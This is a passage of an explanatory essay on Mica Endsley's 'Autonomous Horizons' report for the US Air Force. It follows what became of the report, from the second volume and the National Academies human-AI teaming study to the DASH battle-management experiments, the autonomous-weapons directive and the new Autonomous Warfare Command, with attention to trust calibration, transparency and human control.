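Most of these experiments also have the weakness of showing people several failures in one session. People often miss the first failure but do better at catching later ones. An airman might work with a drone for a year before it fails seriously. The conundrum is mainly about that first failure, which is difficult for either side to stage in a laboratory.

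### Transparency and trust

Endsley's main remedy was transparency, and people on both sides of the dispute agree that operators need to know what automation is doing. Randall Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argued that specialists in human performance should concentrate on this. He included cases in which automation performs as designed but the crew still gets into trouble because the interface gives them too little information.

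Reviews of the experiments have found that transparency can improve awareness and help people recover when automation fails. In many of these experiments, people direct uncrewed vehicles with an aid that sometimes gives bad advice because it lacks information about fog, a roadblock or a change in the commander's intentions. Transparency is well suited to such cases because if the aid displays its assumption that a road is open, an operator who has heard about a roadblock can see why the advice is wrong. Transparency would help much less if an enemy had deceived both the aid and the operator.

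The results are weaker for systems that act on their own. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found benefits from making the automation of individual plant components more transparent. They did not find the same benefits for automation that carried out the steps of a procedure, and they warned against assuming that the principle extends to such software. This is a problem for *Autonomous Horizons* because the Air Force wanted systems that could carry out whole tasks, and Endsley relied on transparency to keep airmen informed about them.

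A good test of whether transparency also calibrates trust has to measure how often people rely on a system when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. A general rise in trust could mean people have become too trusting.

Military evidence does not always make this distinction. *IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) used a model of trust to design a decision aid for engaging targets. The model lists seven qualities a system must have to earn trust: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. Experts who took part in a large exercise gave positive feedback on the aid. Their feedback suggests that military users would accept such an aid, but people may also like an aid that they trust too much. Since the design drew on all seven qualities, the feedback also cannot show what transparency contributed.

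### People and machines together

Endsley's proposals also depended on the expectation that airmen and autonomous systems would do better together than either would alone. Testing this requires measuring the performance of the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. The 2014 meta-analysis ranked degrees of automation from manual work upward. It showed that people usually did better with automation when it worked properly, but it did not show that they did better than the automation could have done alone.

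That second comparison gets harder for people to win as systems improve. Suppose a person reviews every recommendation from an aid that is right 80% of the time, and wrongly rejects 2% of its good advice. The person has to correct 8% of its bad advice for the pair to match the aid alone. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the person has to correct 38% of its bad advice, because there is less of it. Yet the conundrum predicts that people will catch a smaller share of errors as the aid becomes more reliable.

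Developers of AI decision aids hoped that explanations would solve this by helping people judge when to accept advice. Results have been mixed and varied with the setting, so the claim that teams do better is disputed as a general rule. Accuracy was only part of Endsley's case for keeping people involved, however. She also wanted someone to set the system's goals and coordinate it with other forces. A person who adds nothing in routine use might still help when an enemy finds a way to fool the aid.

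Assistants built on language models raise the same questions for many more users. The 2026 commentary *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* describes generative AI as automating every stage of a task at once, from gathering information to specifying an action. It leaves open whether the lumberjack effect applies to such systems, and states that earlier research established the effect only in trained operators working on narrow tasks. The tasks were narrow, but most of the 18 pooled experiments used students, who had far less training than a pilot or a reactor operator. In that respect, the older research may be more relevant to ordinary chatbot users than the commentary suggests.

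Endsley's warning about glib conversational interfaces is plausible for these assistants, because they can write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so their style gives users little help in deciding what to check. The older experiments had clear failures, such as a valve that stuck or a route that led into a storm. But someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject may never discover that the answer was wrong, and so has no reason to trust it less the next time.

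## 2015 to 2026: what the Air Force did with the report

Five months after the report came out, Endsley's successor, Zacharias (2015), presented it to a House subcommittee in *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*. He said that Air Force researchers had "embraced the notion of flexible levels of autonomy", and cited her report for the idea.

Much of the work he described was older than Endsley's report, so the citation doesn't show that the researchers got the idea from her. The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned its autonomy strategy in 2013. Late that year the Pentagon set aside $15 million a year for three years for autonomy projects at military laboratories. One of the seven winning projects, led by the Air Force's laboratory, was a system for directing air, ground and sea vehicles by calling "plays", an approach that also appears in Endsley's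 report. She and the laboratory may have drawn equally on each other's work.

In 2016 the trade publication Inside Defense reported that the Air Force science community's vision for autonomous systems had played a "key role" in the Pentagon's third offset strategy. The strategy aimed to use new technology to cancel out rivals' advantages, as the US had done with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with stealth and precision weapons from the 1970s. In December 2015 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, had listed five building blocks for the strategy, including collaboration between people and machines, and combat teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

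These ideas are close to Endsley's, but a whole community's vision is much broader than one report, and Work could have found the ideas elsewhere. In slides for the U.S. Air Force, Zacharias treated Work's speech as a clue to the conclusions of a study the Defense Science Board had not yet released.

### The second volume

In March 2019 the U.S. Air Force published the second volume, *The Way Forward*, which Zacharias wrote with researchers from its laboratory and its graduate school. Like the first volume, it was advisory, but it gave more space to how to build autonomy, whereas Endsley had concentrated on the people who work with it. Zacharias declined to define autonomy formally, but proposed as a working description that an airman should be able to tell a system what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, without explaining how.

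The volume set three aims for such systems:

- **Proficiency:** a system should sense its surroundings and act on them, switch between simple rules and deliberate planning, work with other machines, and learn from experience.
- **Flexibility:** it should be able to change its task, its role in a team and its way of solving a problem.
- **Trust:** it should meet four "tenets", all of which have counterparts in Endsley's report.

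| Tenet of trust (2019) | What it requires | Counterpart in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive congruence and transparency | The system approaches a problem much as a skilled person would, or at least lets people trace its reasoning | Breaking down problems as people do, and explaining the results |
| Situation awareness | The system monitors its own health and surroundings, and uses this to predict how well it will perform | Assessing its own health and limits |
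| Human-systems integration | Displays and controls suit the people who use them | The interface guidelines |
| Teaming and training | People and systems practise together, including when the system is compromised | Joint training |

Zacharias also reproduced Endsley's diagrams of what a person and a system need to know about each other. He pointed out that if each needs a model of the other, then each also needs a model of the other's model, and so on without end. He expected practical systems to stop at the first step.

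He was less attached to levels of autonomy. The volume recounts the Defense Science Board's advice to abandon them and sets requirements for a system's behaviour instead. But a later chapter adapts a well-known scale of levels, from full manual control to full automation.

Endsley and Zacharias differed more over who should be in charge. Endsley wanted the airman to decide, in normal conditions, when to hand over control. Zacharias wanted systems that could act as a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor, and that could help negotiate changes of role. His example was the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, which he counted as a subordinate until it takes over to prevent a crash. Endsley would have accepted that emergency role, but a machine that supervised an airman in routine work would be much further from what she proposed.

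The two volumes also seem to disagree about human-like machines. Endsley had warned against lifelike faces and gestures. Zacharias listed the absence of facial expressions and body language among the barriers to trust, because human teams use them to convey nuance. Yet he also repeated her warning, citing ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by simple pattern matching and fooled many of its users. Both positions can hold if a system reads an airman's expression but doesn't display one of its own.

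The volume's formal recommendation was that designers should "ensure" trust. Taken alone, the recommendation omits Endsley's condition that trust should match performance, although the volume's discussion does distinguish too much trust from too little.

It is unclear whether the Air Force published the third volume. Some of the material planned for it went into the second volume, which has an appendix on testing. Zacharias left office in 2018, before the second volume came out.

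### The Autonomy Capabilities Team

The most concrete proposal in the second volume was an Autonomy Capabilities Team at the laboratory. Zacharias thought the laboratory's technical directorates could be more focused on process than on products, and that projects spanning several directorates suffered because nobody had clear authority. The team would therefore be outside the directorates, under a chief reporting to the laboratory's commander, and 90% of its personnel spending would go toward building things. With its help, the laboratory would expand its AI staff from about 20 in 2018 to 200 by 2022.

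The laboratory did create an Autonomy Capability Team, known as ACT3. AFRL's *QuEST EVENT* (2025), a web page for a seminar series, calls it an "AI Special Operations organization" with a start-up business model, which is close to the wording of the 2019 proposal. Steven Rogers, one of the volume's main contributors, founded the team, according to his biography at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. DVIDS, the military's media service, lists two videos from September 2023 in which Rogers and three ACT3 colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the volume, discuss it.

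This is the best-documented link between the series and an Air Force decision, but Rogers may already have been planning the team when he helped write the proposal, and the laboratory did not follow the proposal exactly. Aviation Week's *AFRL Opens New Office To Focus On AI-Piloted Aircraft Problems* places the team inside the Sensors Directorate. The link is also to Zacharias's volume rather than Endsley's, and ACT3's stated mission of putting AI into use at scale differs from Endsley's concern.

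### The 2022 study of human-AI teams

Endsley returned to the subject in 2021 as chair of a National Academies committee. The laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing was concerned about whether there was enough research to guide the design of systems in which people work with AI, and had asked the Academies to identify the gaps and set priorities. The committee's eleven members included John Lee, co-author of the 2004 review of trust in automation. They had nine months to produce their report, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022).

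Its main conclusions resemble those of the 2015 report. The National Academies committee expected AI to remain inadequate on its own in most novel situations, and found that people are bad at monitoring complex automation. It therefore recommended designing the person and the AI as a team, in which the person should generally have authority for ethical and practical reasons. The agreement between the reports is not independent confirmation, because Endsley led both projects and the committee based its diagram of the study's topics on a model she had published in 2017.

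Autonomous Horizons described AI software that was brittle, carried hidden biases, and handled noisy images and ordinary language poorly. The committee expected these limitations to change, and by 2026 the one about language was out of date. The committee's concern that an enemy would look for and exploit an AI system's weaknesses depends less on the state of the technology.

The National Academies committee was in some respects more cautious than the 2015 report. It wrote that a team would outperform a person or an AI system alone only if people could predict what the system would do, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. Making accurate decisions with the system's input is hard because, the committee found, people do not judge an AI system's advice independently.

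A calculation in Zacharias's 2016 slides helps show why independence matters. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and a machine 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the pair succeeds 98.5% of the time when only one needs to be right (1 − 0.10 × 0.15) and 76.5% of the time when both must be right (0.90 × 0.85). The higher figure is unrealistic because people who start from the machine's answer tend to repeat its mistakes.

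The committee also described an experiment in which a computer was part of a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The computer could exchange messages in restricted language but did not anticipate what its human crewmates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. They then adopted the computer's habits, and coordination broke down across the crew. This supports Endsley's view that a person and a system need a shared understanding of the situation, and suggests that a common language is not enough.

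The study set out 57 research objectives to pursue over about 15 years. Some of them reopen questions that Endsley had answered in 2015, such as when and how control should pass between person and system, and who should trigger the change. The National Academies committee also wanted to know how much an AI system needs to understand about its human teammates. The Air Force had asked for priorities, but the committee sorted the objectives by timescale and wrote that it could not fully rank them.

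The National Academies committee defended the contentious word "teammate" against three objections. The first was that the word implies a machine is like a person, and the committee replied that people and animals form good teams although they are very different. The second was that it means people give up control, and the committee replied that who belongs to a team is a separate question from who commands it. The third was that it draws designers' attention away from the user, and the committee replied that designing AI to work well in a team makes it more centred on people. The argument has continued in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in a journal on human performance.

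The committee's definition of "teammate" is coherent, but airmen may not use the word that way. In ordinary speech, a teammate has judgment and shares responsibility for the result. If the label leads people to believe that software does either, it creates the same risk Endsley saw in lifelike faces. Researchers could test this by giving people the same system under different names and measuring how often they accept its bad advice.

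### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

In 2015, Endsley told Air & Space Forces Magazine that uncrewed escorts for crewed combat aircraft were "not a program of record, yet". The Air Force now has such a programme, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Its first purpose-built prototypes flew in 2025, so her forecast of five to ten years was about right.

The laboratory has also demonstrated crewed aircraft flying with semi-autonomous ones. It said in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that data from the flights would inform how the Pentagon develops and deploys similar systems. But there is no good public evidence on whether Collaborative Combat Aircraft follow Endsley's guidelines. That depends on how pilots give them orders, how transparent the aircraft are, and how much attention pilots can spare while flying their own.

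The second volume shows the laboratory's thinking more clearly by describing a play-calling system for one person directing several uncrewed vehicles. To have a building watched from the air, the operator only has to specify the type of play and the location. The software compares sensors, fuel and travel time to recommend a vehicle, plans a route around no-fly zones, and warns the operator if the vehicle will be late. The operator can add information the software lacks, such as the current visibility, or fly the vehicle by hand. This is close to Endsley's flexible autonomy, but a fighter pilot would have less time to use it than an operator at a control station.

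The laboratory is still researching how autonomous aircraft can keep operating without a communications link, a problem Endsley had considered more urgent than escorts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AFRL broadens AI research to integrate electronic warfare* describes planned software that would reassign missions within a group of autonomous aircraft when they lost contact with headquarters or some were shot down. If the software changed the plan while the link was down, commanders' information would be out of date when contact returned. For shared situation awareness in Endsley's sense, the aircraft would then have to report what they had changed and why.

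### Experiments with decision aids

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas on AI for battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. After the first, an officer said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time", according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a repost of the official announcement. In each of the other two experiments, six companies and one military team built software for experienced battle managers and other personnel to try.

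| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best available weapon for a known target | Plan a course of action, such as an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base |
| Time for the software to respond | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people without it | Not published | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of the software's answers | About the same as people's | 97% valid, for the best tool |
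| Quality of people's answers | About the same as the software's | 48% valid |

The DASH 2 figures come from *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account.

The DASH 3 comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against people's overall results. The Air Force also put participants under time pressure and chose problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reported that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind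 the best tool had reformatted the data and translated the written material so its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

Endsley urged designers to be careful with software that generates options. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or more than 300 per problem. A person who spent the whole hour reviewing one tool's solutions would have about 0.6 seconds for each. Software would have to discard or rank most of them, so it would make much of the choice before a person saw any options.

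The published results also leave out the measurements that would test her argument. The wing that had commissioned the National Academies study collected data on operators' workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the official account gives no figures for either. For DASH 3, the Air Force published results for people and for software, but not for people using the software, so the results don't show whether the two together did better than the software alone.

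Operators came to trust the tools more as they used them. One lieutenant told Henley that she had begun as a sceptic, and that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. Her account suggests she was still checking the plans, but how well calibrated her trust was depends on what she did with the bad ones. A tool that is right 97% of the time produces about one bad plan in 33, which is rare enough for the automation conundrum to apply. The Air Force has not published how often operators caught bad plans.

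### Weapons rules and a new command

In 2015 Endsley, the U.S. Air Force's outgoing chief scientist, told reporters that there were "no plans" to remove people from the release of weapons. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, kept the 2012 requirement for human judgment and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One principle is that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endsley had called for a similar manual override, but the idea was common well before 2015, so the resemblance is not evidence that her report influenced the revision.

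It is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed the directive since then. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement about what an autonomous weapon is, and that the existing definitions needed an update.

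Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. Endsley's scale would put a weapon supervised this way under "supervisory control", one level below full autonomy. An officer who promised that the Air Force would not field fully autonomous weapons could therefore mean either that a person would choose every target or only that a person could intervene.

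The Pentagon is reorganising around autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, described it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service, including the Air Force, will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials were still working out the arrangements. There is no public evidence yet that Endsley's guidelines will shape how the command's operators and machines divide their work.
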